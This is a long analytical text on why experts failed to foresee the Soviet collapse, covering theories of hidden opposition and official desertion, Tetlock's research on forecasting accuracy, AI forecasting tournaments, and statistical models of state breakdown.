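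The theory's most important implication, that the opposition already exists in secret, is the hardest to check. Kuran himself notes that after a revolution people have good reason to claim they always hated the old government, which makes memoirs and interviews from after 1989 weak evidence for his theory. The thresholds at which people join a protest may also be too unstable to measure. The sociologist Kurzman (2004), in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation*, found that people experienced the Iranian Revolution mainly as confusion. They acted on guesses about what others would do, and those guesses could change very quickly. This supports the idea that expectations matter, but people that confused may not know how large a crowd they would need to see before joining it.

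### Measuring concealed opposition

Some communist governments tried to find out what people really thought. Every issue of Czechoslovakia's official bulletin on public opinion carried a reminder to researchers that it was not for the public, "not even for your friends and acquaintances". A state institute in Leipzig surveyed young East Germans, and its director presented the tables at a conference in 1991, after East Germany had ceased to exist. Officials who read such material knew more about public opinion than ordinary citizens did, though people who fear the government may also lie to its pollsters.

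Researchers now use a *list experiment*, a survey method that hides individual answers. They divide people at random into two groups. One group sees, for example, three harmless statements, and each person says only how many they agree with. The other group sees the same three and a sensitive fourth, such as "I support the government". If the averages are 1.8 and 2.3, about 50 per cent must agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody can tell who. Researchers then compare this figure with the share who agree when asked directly.

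In China, *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick, 2024) found that more than 90 per cent of people supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50 to 70 per cent did in list experiments. The results also suggested that fear of repression kept about 40 per cent from joining protests against the government. In Russia, *Solid Support or Secret Dissent?* (Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub, 2022) reported an online survey of about 3,000 people in the first weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. When asked directly, 68 per cent supported the war, but the list experiment put support at 53 per cent.

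These gaps may be partly an effect of the method. In *Is Putin's Popularity (Still) Real?*, Timothy Frye and colleagues (2023) found that their list experiments made Putin look 10 to 20 percentage points less popular than ordinary polls did. They then tested the method on placebo questions, where people had no reason to lie, and again got figures that were too low, apparently because longer lists make some people undercount. They concluded that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested. The method is also imprecise. With 1,500 people in each group, the margin of error is typically about six percentage points either way, which is large compared with a 15-point gap.

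The experiments are good evidence that many people in China hide their opinions, and weaker evidence that many Russians do. They do not show that either government is close to falling. Hidden opposition of 30 or 40 per cent is a precondition for a cascade, but two countries with equally large hidden opposition can have thresholds as different as those in the first two rows of the table. Finding out whether the opposition was growing would also take more than one such survey.

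### Officials who stop obeying

Eastern Europe had seen large crowds before 1989. East Germans rose in 1953 and Hungarians in 1956, and Poles founded Solidarity in 1980. Slantchev and Matush (2019) reject the common claim that nobody foresaw the revolutions of 1989. The bigger surprise was arguably that most of the governments hardly defended themselves. Citizens' thresholds for joining a protest cannot fully explain this, because a government with a loyal army can shoot at even very large crowds.

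In *Stealing the State* (1998), the political scientist Steven Solnick compared the Soviet collapse to a bank run, with officials as the depositors. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so it can't repay everyone at once. A depositor who hears that others are withdrawing their money should hurry to do the same, even if the bank was sound that morning. Moscow could likewise punish a few disobedient officials but not thousands. Once officials expected their colleagues to take what they could, those who waited risked being left with nothing.

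Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that an official runs an office with assets worth 100 to her. If she stays loyal and Moscow keeps control, her career is worth 120. If she stays loyal and Moscow loses control, someone else takes the assets and she gets nothing. If she takes them herself, she gains 100 if Moscow loses control, but suffers a punishment worth −50 if it does not. Let *p* be the chance that Moscow keeps control. She stays loyal when

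120*p* > 100(1 − *p*) − 50*p*, which means when *p* is above about 0.37.

If reform makes punishment milder, so that an official Moscow catches keeps half of what she took, the −50 becomes +50, and she stays loyal only when *p* is above about 0.59. An official who thinks Moscow's chances are even would have obeyed before the reform, but now she helps herself. Each official who does this weakens Moscow, which lowers *p* for the rest.

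Officials who sincerely believed in the Soviet system could still have joined the run because they were afraid of being last. This is the main difference from Kuran's theory, in which private hostility to the regime drives the process.

Solnick studied three Soviet institutions: the Communist Youth League, or Komsomol, the system that assigned graduates to jobs, and military conscription. The Komsomol is the clearest case. Under Gorbachev, Moscow tried to make it livelier by giving its branches more control over their money and letting them set up businesses. State enterprises held much of their money as accounting credits that they could not freely turn into cash. The Komsomol's new youth centres could convert these credits, and took a share. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, later the richest man in Russia, started out in one of these centres. Officials also used the reforms to move the organisation's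 property into companies that they or their friends ran. The Komsomol dissolved itself in September 1991.

With conscription, the asset was the young men whom local officials had always been responsible for delivering to the army. As Moscow weakened, more officials stopped delivering them, until the army had to use paratroops to enforce the draft. For the same reason, state enterprises raised prices and kept the profits, and republics withheld payments to Moscow.

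Solnick also asked why China, which decentralised at least as much, had no such run. He argued that Chinese leaders had given local governments a clearer claim to part of their revenue and had kept the ability to discipline officials who took more, so loyalty was still well rewarded and theft was still risky. The comparison makes his theory more convincing because it identifies a difference that existed before the two countries' paths diverged. It was not the only difference, however, since China also had no republics with a right to secede.

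### The ruling elite in Eastern Europe

In *Uncivil Society*, the historians Stephen Kotkin and Gross also describe 1989 as a series of "political bank runs". By "uncivil society" they mean the communist establishment: party officials, state managers, army officers, the political police and the most privileged intellectuals. With their families, these people made up perhaps 5 to 7 per cent of the population. They controlled nearly all the property and every important organisation, and they often studied, worked and lived together.

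According to Kotkin and Gross, the communist elites of Eastern Europe were powerful but could not correct their mistakes. Officials preferred subordinates less able than themselves, who posed less of a threat, and subordinates reported what their superiors wanted to hear. In the 1970s the governments borrowed from the West to pay for consumer goods, then borrowed more to repay the loans. They also refused to admit that ordinary conflicts could exist under socialism, so a strike over meat prices or a student protest about a cancelled play could threaten the whole system. When Gorbachev withdrew the threat of Soviet tanks, some elites gave up power, while others tried to hold on and faced the political equivalent of a bank run.

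Hungary is a clear example of a regime that many of its own officials no longer cared to preserve. Some wanted to own state assets rather than manage them, and a larger number had come to favour competition between parties. The opposition was so small that reformers within the Communist Party helped to strengthen it, partly because they needed someone to negotiate with.

Kotkin and Gross scorn the idea that organised dissidents brought down these regimes. At the beginning of 1989 the Czechoslovak security service counted at most 500 active dissidents, about 60 of whom formed the core. Yet about 10,000 people gathered in the centre of Prague on 28 October and 200,000 on 19 November, and on 27 November a general strike of about a million people shut down the country. These figures are evidence against the dissidents having organised the protests, but they fit a cascade well, since a cascade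 needs only a few people to go first. The book's bank run is therefore broader than Solnick's, including crowds of previously passive citizens as well as officials looking after themselves.

### How one republic encouraged the next

Nationalism spread through the Soviet Union in a similar way. For *Nationalist Mobilization and the Collapse of the Soviet State* (2002), the political scientist Mark Beissinger collected records of thousands of Soviet demonstrations and violent clashes between 1987 and 1992. He found that the national movements were connected, forming what he calls a tide, in which each success made the next attempt easier.

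The movements that began early, in the Baltic republics, Armenia and Georgia, had strong advantages. The people of these republics were fairly urban and well educated and had a firm sense of national identity, and many in the Baltic remembered independence. Movements that started later often had fewer advantages, but they could copy methods that had worked, and they faced a government that had already backed down. In August 1989 as many as two million people formed a human chain across the three Baltic republics. In January 1990 Ukrainian activists organised a similar chain from Kyiv to Lviv.

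People also learned from crackdowns elsewhere in the union. In April 1989 Soviet troops killed about twenty people while breaking up a demonstration in Tbilisi, the Georgian capital. The killings turned Georgians against the union, and the public investigation that followed made army commanders reluctant to risk being blamed for another such operation. Beissinger argues that the authorities became less able to use force just as more republics were challenging them.

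His evidence explains much of why specialists underestimated nationalism, because they treated the fifteen republics as separate cases. Looking at Ukraine alone in 1987, they could reasonably conclude that secession was very unlikely. But if each republic's chance of leaving depends on how many others have defied Moscow without punishment, fifteen risks that look small separately can combine into a large risk that the union breaks up. The ten-person example applies equally to republics.

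Nationalist movements were weak in most of Central Asia and in Belorussia, yet these republics also became independent in 1991. Popular mobilisation cannot have been the main reason for their independence.

### Which explanation fits where

East Germany and Czechoslovakia are the best cases for Kuran's argument. Open opposition was tiny in the summer of 1989 and enormous by November, and the crowds grew while most officials were still at their posts. Officials did matter at one point, when their decision to let the Leipzig march pass on 9 October made all later marches safer.

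Both mechanisms operated in Romania. On 21 December 1989 Ceaușescu summoned a crowd to the centre of Bucharest to show its support, and part of it began to jeer on live state television. Millions of people learned at the same moment that others felt as they did. *Streets and Crowds in (Post-) Communist Romania* uses Kuran's thresholds to explain what followed: the more people dislike a regime in private, the less open opposition they need to see before they dare to join in. But Ceaușescu fell only when the army deserted him.

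Desertion explains Hungary much better than a cascade does, because there were few large protests and many officials wanted a way out. Neither theory explains Poland well. Solidarity had ten million members in 1980 and 1981, so the opposition was already public. Preference falsification may still explain the size of the Communists' defeat in June 1989, when a secret ballot let Poles vote as they wished without risk.

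Desertion by officials explains the collapse of the Soviet Union as a whole better than Kuran's model does. In his model, the people who hate the regime most move first, but in the Soviet Union the general secretary took the first steps, and he wanted to save it. Crowds were decisive in the Baltic republics, Armenia and Georgia, and they mattered in Moscow during the coup. But most Soviet citizens never demonstrated against the union, and in March 1991 a large majority of those who voted wanted to keep it.

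The officials' behavior largely fit Solnick's theory. Roughly four million people left the Communist Party between early 1990 and mid-1991. Leonid Kravchuk, the Ukrainian party's former ideology chief, became the elected president of an independent Ukraine. In Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan, the party leaders became presidents of the new states with little pressure from crowds. During the August coup, commanders of the KGB's special forces held back from attacking the Russian parliament, partly because they doubted that other units would support them and expected to be blamed if the attack went wrong.

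Hidden opinions were almost impossible to measure in a censored country, but officials who took property, withheld taxes or failed to deliver recruits left shortfalls in the records. By 1990, Soviet newspapers and Western analysts were reporting many of these shortfalls. An analyst who had treated them as the start of something like a bank run, and not only as signs of a bad economy, would have had a year or more of warning that Moscow was losing control of its own officials.

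## How accurate experts' political forecasts are

In 1988, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked a group of Soviet specialists whether the Communist Party would still be in control in 1993. He later went back to 38 of them and found that 11 had been right and 27 wrong. This is better evidence than anything specialists wrote about themselves after 1991, because Tetlock recorded their answers before the collapse and asked them all the same question.

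Eleven out of 38 is also more than one would expect from the usual account that the collapse surprised everyone. But the question was only about the party, so a specialist could answer it correctly while expecting the Soviet Union to stay together.

Tetlock also asked specialists on South Africa whether white-minority rule would survive, and specialists on Canada whether Quebec would secede. Across these two countries and the Soviet Union, experts who had been at least 80 per cent confident were right no more than 40 per cent of the time. The experts who were wrong about Canada had expected Quebec to secede, and it did not. Telling experts to worry more about collapse would therefore have improved the Soviet forecasts but made the Canadian ones worse.

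### Explaining a failed forecast

Tetlock then asked the specialists how far they agreed with various explanations of what had happened. Those who had been wrong agreed more strongly than those who had been right with explanations that protected their original view.

One such defence was the close-call counterfactual, a claim that history nearly took another course. Specialists who had expected the party to keep power could say that the August coup would have succeeded if the plotters had been more determined or more sober. Those who had expected Canada to break up could point to Quebec's 1995 referendum, which the separatists lost by 50.6 per cent to 49.4. Others said that only their timing was wrong and the event they predicted would still happen. A third group decided that politics was too unpredictable for anyone to forecast, so a wrong forecast was no evidence that they had misunderstood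 the country.

Any of these could be true in a particular case. The Quebec vote, for example, was close. But if a close call excuses experts who were wrong, it should also reduce the credit given to those who were right. If the coup nearly succeeded, the 11 specialists who had predicted the end of party rule were lucky and should have taken less credit. According to the review *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, experts often called their own errors near misses, but almost none said that a rival's failed prediction should be forgiven for the same reason. Some people who ended up sceptical about forecasting had been quite sure of their ability when they began.

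The defence that a forecast was wrong only about timing gets weaker as the delay grows. Michel Garder used it for a forecast that was off by 21 years. Tetlock's experts had accepted a five-year deadline when they answered, and if forecasters could extend their deadlines afterwards, a prediction that a state will fall could never be proved wrong.

### Whether experts do better than chance

These questions belonged to a much larger project, which Tetlock described in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over almost twenty years, he collected forecasts from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. Most had doctorates, and on average they had worked in their field for 12 years. Tetlock typically gave them three possible outcomes and asked how likely each was. For example, a governing party might lose ground, hold its position or become stronger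 at the next election, or the economy might grow by less than 1.75 per cent, more than 3.25 per cent or somewhere in between. Most of the forecasts looked one, three or five years ahead.

Tetlock's experts did slightly better than chimpanzees throwing darts, though people often say they did no better. A "chimpanzee" in this comparison gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one third. The experts also did far better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, whose forecasts were very poor. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues complain that reviewers keen to expose false expertise exaggerated how poorly the experts had done.

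The margin over chance was small partly because the experts were overconfident. An invented example shows how much overconfidence can worsen a score. Suppose that an expert's favourite among three outcomes comes true 40 per cent of the time. She knows something, since random choice would be right only 33 per cent of the time. But if she gives her favourite 80 per cent every time and splits the rest equally, her average Brier score over the three outcomes is 0.30, which is worse than the chimpanzee's 0.22 because lower scores are better. If she had given her favourite 40 per cent and the others 30 per cent each, she would have done slightly better than the chimpanzee.

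Chance is a low benchmark. The experts were less accurate than a simple rule that the recent past will continue, and much less accurate than more elaborate statistical models. Specialists forecast little better within their own subject than people from other fields did, although they were more confident there. However, the simple rule is little help in forecasting ruptures. It would have missed the Soviet collapse and still done well on average, because most countries change little in most years.

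The economist Bryan Caplan thinks Tetlock was too hard on the experts. He argues that the questions were difficult and offered only a few answers, none of them absurd. Had there been absurd answers to reject, the experts would have done much better than random guessing. This objection to the comparison with chance is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the experts did worse than a rule that any of them could have applied in a few seconds.

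Bueno de Mesquita (2010) makes a different objection in *Judging Judgment*. He accepts that experts forecast badly, but argues that Tetlock chose people for how many facts they knew and paid too little attention to their methods. In his view, knowing a great deal about China does not train someone to turn facts into predictions. Bueno de Mesquita is a political scientist who forecasts with game theory, the mathematics of how people act when the result depends on what others do. He cites hundreds of published forecasts from models like his own, many of them about bargaining within the European Union. He was defending his own work, and admits that rival models did better in one large test in 2006. His examples also differ greatly from the Soviet case. In a negotiation over a European law, an analyst can list the participants, what each of them wants and how much influence they have. Nobody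 could have made such a list in 1988 for the struggle over the Soviet Union, because several of the governments that ended the union did not yet exist in any independent form.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

Some of Tetlock's experts were much better forecasters than others, and the difference was explained by their style of thinking rather than their years of experience. Tetlock borrowed his terms for these styles from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. A hedgehog knows one big thing and tries to explain everything with it, while a fox knows many smaller things, distrusts grand theories and combines evidence that may conflict. Most people fall somewhere between the two. The foxes were better calibrated and better at giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that did not.

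One reason is that foxes learned more from surprises. In part of the project, Tetlock asked experts to estimate in advance how likely an outcome was if their own view of a country was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. Once the outcome was known, he could use these answers to calculate how much they should change their minds.

Suppose that in 1988 a specialist is 75 per cent sure that the Soviet system is basically stable. She thinks that the party has a 90 per cent chance of keeping power for five years if she is right, and a 30 per cent chance if her critics are. The party then falls. She had given this a 10 per cent chance on her own view and a 70 per cent chance on theirs, so her confidence in her view should become

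(0.75 × 0.1) / (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 0.30.

Her confidence in her original view should drop by 45 percentage points. Tetlock found that foxes made about 59 per cent of the required change, and hedgehogs only 19 per cent. In this example, a fox would end up about 48 per cent sure of her original view, and a hedgehog about 66 per cent sure. In some exercises, hedgehogs became more confident in a theory after it had failed.

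Hedgehogs offered the same defences as the Soviet specialists, and also claimed to have made "the right mistake", because it is better to warn of a danger that never comes than to miss a real one. The foxes stayed ahead even when Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for such arguments. However, the hedgehogs' errors tended to cancel out. The average of all their forecasts was about as accurate as the average of all the foxes', and it beat 95 per cent of the individual hedgehogs. A government that consults several people with strong and conflicting theories may therefore do well if it averages their forecasts instead of relying on the most persuasive person.

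Although foxes forecast better than hedgehogs, Tetlock found that encouraging them to imagine more possibilities could make their forecasts worse. He asked experts how likely it was that Canada would break up or stay together, and their probabilities added up to 1, as they should. He then divided the same futures into detailed stories, with separatist election victories, referendum results, recessions and varying amounts of ill feeling, and asked for the probability of each. The total rose to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 for foxes. Each story seemed plausible once the experts had pictured it, and foxes were particularly good at picturing things. When foxes had to reduce their probabilities to add up to 1 again, they did not return to their original estimates, and their forecasts became no better than the hedgehogs'.

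The Sovietologists were at fault for not imagining a collapse, but anyone who did imagine one in detail might still have misjudged how likely it was.

### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Some hedgehogs objected that five years was too short for the deep forces they had identified to take effect. They could not all have been right, because they disagreed about what those forces were. Tetlock could partly test the objection because, in 1988 and 1997, he had asked a few forecasters to make predictions 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. He was able to score the last of these in 2022.

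He chose slow-moving subjects that forecasters might have some chance of predicting. In both years he gave them a list of 21 candidates, nearly all countries, and asked how likely each was to declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion. In 1997 he also asked about 40 possible secessions and border changes. By 2022 three countries on the nuclear lists had declared themselves nuclear powers, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Nine of the 40 secessions and border changes had happened, including the secession of South Sudan and Russia's seizures of territory from Georgia and Ukraine.

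The table gives Brier scores averaged over all three horizons. The last column shows the score of a hypothetical forecaster who knew in advance how often such changes would happen overall and gave that frequency as the probability every time.

| Subject | Specialists | Non-specialists | Overall rate every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.077 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.128 |

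Specialists in nuclear weapons were clearly better than other well-educated forecasters. Specialists in borders and secession were no better than non-specialists, who did very slightly better, though by a margin that chance could easily explain. Specialists and non-specialists both beat the imaginary forecaster on both subjects, so even the border questions were partly predictable.

In the counts that Tetlock and colleagues publish, nuclear specialists gave better than even odds in 74 per cent of their forecasts about changes that later happened, compared with 41 per cent for non-specialists. For border changes, the figures were 37 per cent for specialists and 34 per cent for non-specialists, so both groups missed most of the changes. These figures exclude forecasts of exactly 50 per cent. Forecasts of border change were on average too low at every horizon, although only the five-year gap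 was too large to attribute to chance.

Nuclear proliferation is probably easier to forecast than secession because building a bomb takes years and requires reactors or enrichment plants that outsiders can watch. In 1997 one forecaster wrote that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away, which was almost exactly right. Secession requires no comparable equipment. The Soviet republics' borders and parliaments had been visible for decades, but observers could not tell from them whether or when the republics' leaders would use them to secede.

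Most of the forecasters also underestimated how quickly small risks add up over time, so their estimates rose too slowly from their starting points as the horizon lengthened to 10 and 25 years.

The study was very small. Thirteen people took part in 1988, four of them nuclear specialists. Of the 34 in 1997, 11 counted as specialists in nuclear weapons and nine as specialists in borders or secession. They spent roughly a minute on each country. Their scale went up in steps of 10 percentage points, so a forecaster who thought something had a 3 per cent chance had to answer zero, and 65 per cent of all the answers were zeros. Tetlock and colleagues point all this out, adding that they measured expertise crudely and picked questions that favoured the forecasters. The study is the closest thing there is to a long-range test of such forecasts, but its border questions began only in 1997, six years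 after the Soviet Union broke up, so no participant was asked about that break-up.

Tetlock and colleagues also applied close-call counterfactuals to their own results, this time for every forecaster. They rescored the forecasts as if Quebec, Scotland and Iraqi Kurdistan had each won independence. Scores got slightly worse, and specialists still had no advantage.

In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5 per cent, on average, while the others said 13 per cent. No weapon was used, so the specialists scored better. Had one been used, they would have scored considerably worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. Whenever experts think a disaster less likely than other people do, they will have the better record until it happens, and that record will give people a reason to believe them.

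For events like these, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, which penalizes forecasters much more heavily for all but ruling out something that then occurs. A forecaster who gave the event a 1 per cent chance receives a penalty of 4.6, twice that of a forecaster who gave it 10 per cent. Under the Brier score the penalties are 0.98 and 0.81, so forecasters lose little by rounding a small risk down to almost zero.

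### Overconfidence and how far training reduces it

Tetlock's next large study was the Good Judgment Project, which he led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. It competed in a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. More than 2,000 volunteers made nearly a million forecasts about world politics, such as whether a certain leader would be out of office by a certain date. The most accurate became known as superforecasters. Choosing such people reduced forecasting error by roughly 25 to 40 per cent, and a short training course reduced it by about 10 per cent.

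Nearly all of these questions had an answer within a year, and many within a few months. The project is strong evidence that some people are reliably good at short-range political forecasting and that others can improve. But a superforecaster forecasting a year ahead in 1988 could have correctly predicted that the Soviet Union would last until 1989 without foreseeing its collapse in 1991.

As a group, the volunteers were somewhat overconfident. Events they gave a 95 per cent chance happened about 85 per cent of the time. Government officials might do better, because forecasting other countries' behaviour is part of their job, but they might also have grown used to sounding sure. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected about 63,000 judgements from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO member and partner countries. They were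 studying at four defence colleges, and nearly everyone on the courses took part.

When these officials said that a statement had a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true about 58 per cent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 per cent to everything. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they did have some knowledge, but their overconfidence hurt their scores more than that knowledge helped. Friedman calculates that 96 per cent of them would have scored better if they had been less certain of every answer.

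Most of the questions were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Only some were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. The officials were, if anything, more overconfident on the forecasts, though those questions may have been harder. They answered the survey's 30 to 40 questions in one sitting, so Friedman measured their first instincts.

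Official forecasts that analysts have had time to think about look different. Friedman reports that David Mandel and Alan Barnes found underconfidence in 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts covering the Middle East. Nicholas Miller checked 199 judgements on nuclear proliferation in American National Intelligence Estimates and found that the early ones were overconfident but later ones were better. Perhaps colleagues and reviewers tone down analysts' instincts, or analysts are more careful when they put their names to a forecast. A minister who asks an adviser for a quick opinion in a crisis will get an instinctive judgement.

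Friedman found that two minutes of training helped. He had a random selection of the officials read about how overconfident earlier groups had been, and their average score improved from 0.291 to 0.274. They would still have scored better by answering 50 per cent every time.

He also found that the officials tended to overestimate the likelihood of whatever statement they were asked about. He asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram, the Nigerian armed group, had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others the reverse. The two average answers should add up to 100 per cent, but over 280 questions paired this way, they came to 110. The effect is modest, but experts asked whether a regime will survive will probably rate its chances higher than if they were asked whether it will fall. For most of the Cold War, specialists studied how the Soviet system kept going,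 which is much closer to asking whether it would survive.

### AI systems as forecasters

Since 2024 the forecasting website Metaculus has held tournaments between professional forecasters and bots, programs that search for news on a question and then use AI language models to produce a probability. The professionals won easily at first. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals has now beaten a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to distinguish from luck. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points.

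The points measure the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened. If the professionals gave the true outcome 50 per cent, a 20-point lead means that the bots gave it about 41 per cent, and a 0.26-point lead means 49.9 per cent. These are averages, so the teams could still differ a good deal on any one question. Four of the ten professionals also beat every bot.

*FutureEval Spring Results*, which covers the previous tournament, lists 99 questions that both teams answered. Sixty-three needed a yes or no, 27 a number and nine a choice from several options. Topics included business, elections, the climate and sport. Both teams predicted, for example, how many cars Tesla would deliver in three months and whether OpenAI would file to sell its shares to the public by the middle of March. All the questions had answers within about four months. A new tournament starts every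 four months, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), so the summer questions cannot have covered a much longer period.

*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 the best AI model on ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasts, was still behind the superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081 (lower is better). By July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from the superforecasters, as it announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A computer generates about half of the test's questions from data series such as share prices and counts of violent incidents. The rest come from prediction websites and more often call for judgement about a single event.

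Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the superforecasters gave their answers in 2024, mostly working alone, so improving models are being compared with a fixed set of old forecasts. It also points out that one earlier model more or less copied the betting prices on a question when it could see them. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the matter, but its complaint about old forecasts is fair, and the Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its comparison gets less reliable with time. The complaint does not apply to Wilson's result, because the Metaculus professionals answered the same new questions as the bots. In the spring, the professionals could also read and discuss one another's forecasts, which Metaculus hid from the bots.

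The best evidence on politics is the Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions that is open to people and machines. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the winner of Nepal's elections and an American attack on Iran as typical subjects. An AI system came third in the spring of 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, while the summer contest was still running, an AI system was in first place and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, and now thinks that they nearly can. He works with one of the companies that make them, although his conclusion also goes against the interests of his own profession. A more purely political comparison may follow from Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI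 forecasts and rationales* (2026), which gives the probabilities that experts and AI systems assigned to the same events.

AI systems have caught up with some of the best human forecasters at the kind of forecasting those people are known to do well. This doesn't show whether either could foresee a rupture. Metaculus runs dozens of its own bots on standard instructions, which include a reminder that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo" because the world usually changes slowly. This is sound advice for a four-month question, and two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions in the spring tournament resolved as no. But most of Tetlock's Soviet specialists followed much the same advice in 1988 and failed to foresee the collapse.

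The tournaments can hardly test forecasts of rare events such as state breakdowns. If a state has a 2 per cent chance of breaking down in a given year, its chance of doing so within four months is about 0.7 per cent. A tournament would need questions on about 150 such states to include one breakdown on average, and a forecaster who answered zero every time would get an excellent score.

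## Statistical forecasts of state failure and regime breakdown

State breakdowns are too rare for forecasting tournaments, but the historical record contains more than a hundred of them and thousands of country-years without one. Since the 1990s, political scientists have used that record to build statistical models that estimate which countries are most likely to break down next.

### How the models work

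Most of these models treat one country in one year, such as Kenya in 1990, as a single case, or "country-year". Researchers choose an outcome to forecast, such as a civil war or a coup, and mark every country-year in which one began. They then collect predictors, which are facts about each country from an earlier year, such as its income or type of government. A statistical procedure weights the predictors to separate the countries that broke down from those that did not. The model can then use this year's figures to estimate each country's probability of breakdown in a later year, or at least to rank countries by risk.

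With enough predictors, a model can match the past perfectly by treating coincidences as patterns. If several governments happened to fall after wet summers, the model may give rain a large weight. Researchers therefore fit the model to some years and test it on others. Hegre (2020) describes this procedure in VIEWS, a system that forecasts deaths in armed conflict. Using data up to December 2015, for example, his team forecast each of the next 36 months. They trained a separate version of each model for each forecast horizon, so that each version could specialise in the near or the more distant future.

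### The Political Instability Task Force

The best-known model comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), by Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, covered every country with more than half a million people from 1955 to 2003.

They counted civil wars, mass killings by the state and "adverse regime changes" as instability. An adverse regime change could be a sharp move from democracy towards autocracy, a radical revolution, the collapse of central authority or the contested break-up of a federation. Their list includes the end of the Soviet Union, dated August to December 1991. But they left out peaceful moves to democracy, so Poland and Hungary count as stable in 1989, and Romania appears only because people died there. A model like this therefore forecasts some violence that may leave institutions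 intact, but doesn't forecast institutional ruptures that come through a peaceful move to democracy.

Goldstone's team found 141 episodes of instability in about 7,500 country-years, a base rate of 1.9 per cent. They matched each of the 117 episodes that had usable data with three stable countries from the same region and year, and compared all four countries using data from two years earlier. For example, they compared an African country that broke down in 1969 with three stable African countries, using data from 1967. Medical researchers use the same method to study rare diseases.

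Only four predictors remained. The table shows how much each one multiplies the odds of instability two years later. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.

| Predictor | Compared with | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Partial democracy with factionalism | Full autocracy | 36.9 |
| Partial autocracy | Full autocracy | 6.4 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | Full autocracy | 6.2 |
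| Full democracy | Full autocracy | 2.7 (could be chance) |
| Armed conflict in four or more neighbouring countries | Fewer than four | 22.0 |
| High infant mortality | Low infant mortality | 6.6 |
| State discrimination against a minority | No such discrimination | 1.9 |

"Factionalism" means a winner-take-all struggle between polarised blocs, as in Thailand before the coup of 2006. The figure of 36.9 is imprecise, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 101. Once the researchers accounted for a country's type of regime, most of the other variables they tried, including inflation, inequality and ethnic diversity, added little to the forecasts. More complicated methods, such as neural networks, did not do substantially better.

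The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the ratings for factionalism partly reflect political violence, so the model might be using violence to predict violence. Goldstone and his co-authors added separate measures of violence and protest, and found that regime type mattered just as much as before. This answers most of the objection, but raters who knew that a regime later broke down may still have been quicker to see factions in it.

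The model correctly classified 80.3 per cent of the cases that led to instability and 81.8 per cent of the stable ones. With data from four years beforehand instead of two, it still classified about 75 per cent correctly.

### Why most alarms are false

When a model with 80 per cent accuracy forecasts rare events, nearly all of its warnings will be false. In 1,000 country-years with a base rate of 2 per cent, a model that correctly classifies 80 per cent of breakdowns and 80 per cent of stable years would flag 16 of the 20 breakdowns. It would also flag 196 of the 980 stable years, so about 92 per cent of its warnings would be false.

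| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No breakdown | 196 | 784 | 980 |
| Total | 212 | 788 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 212 alarms, about 7.5 per cent, are correct. Stable years so outnumber breakdowns that even a modest error rate among them produces far more false alarms than true ones. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate in stable years would have to fall from 20 per cent to 1.6 per cent.

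The Task Force's test gave almost the same result. For each year from 1995 to 2004, the researchers fitted the model only to earlier data and ranked the world's countries by risk. Twenty-one countries then became unstable, and 18 of them had been in the riskiest fifth. That fifth contained 251 country-years, so if each is counted as a warning, 7.2 per cent of the warnings were correct. Predicting stability for every country in every year would have missed every breakdown but been right 98 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for the model.

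The matched sample greatly overstated how often the cases the model rated riskiest would become unstable. In that sample, 87 per cent of the cases in the riskiest tenth did, partly because the researchers had selected the sample so that a quarter of all its cases became unstable. In the worldwide test, 14 of the roughly 125 cases in the riskiest tenth became unstable, or about 11 per cent.

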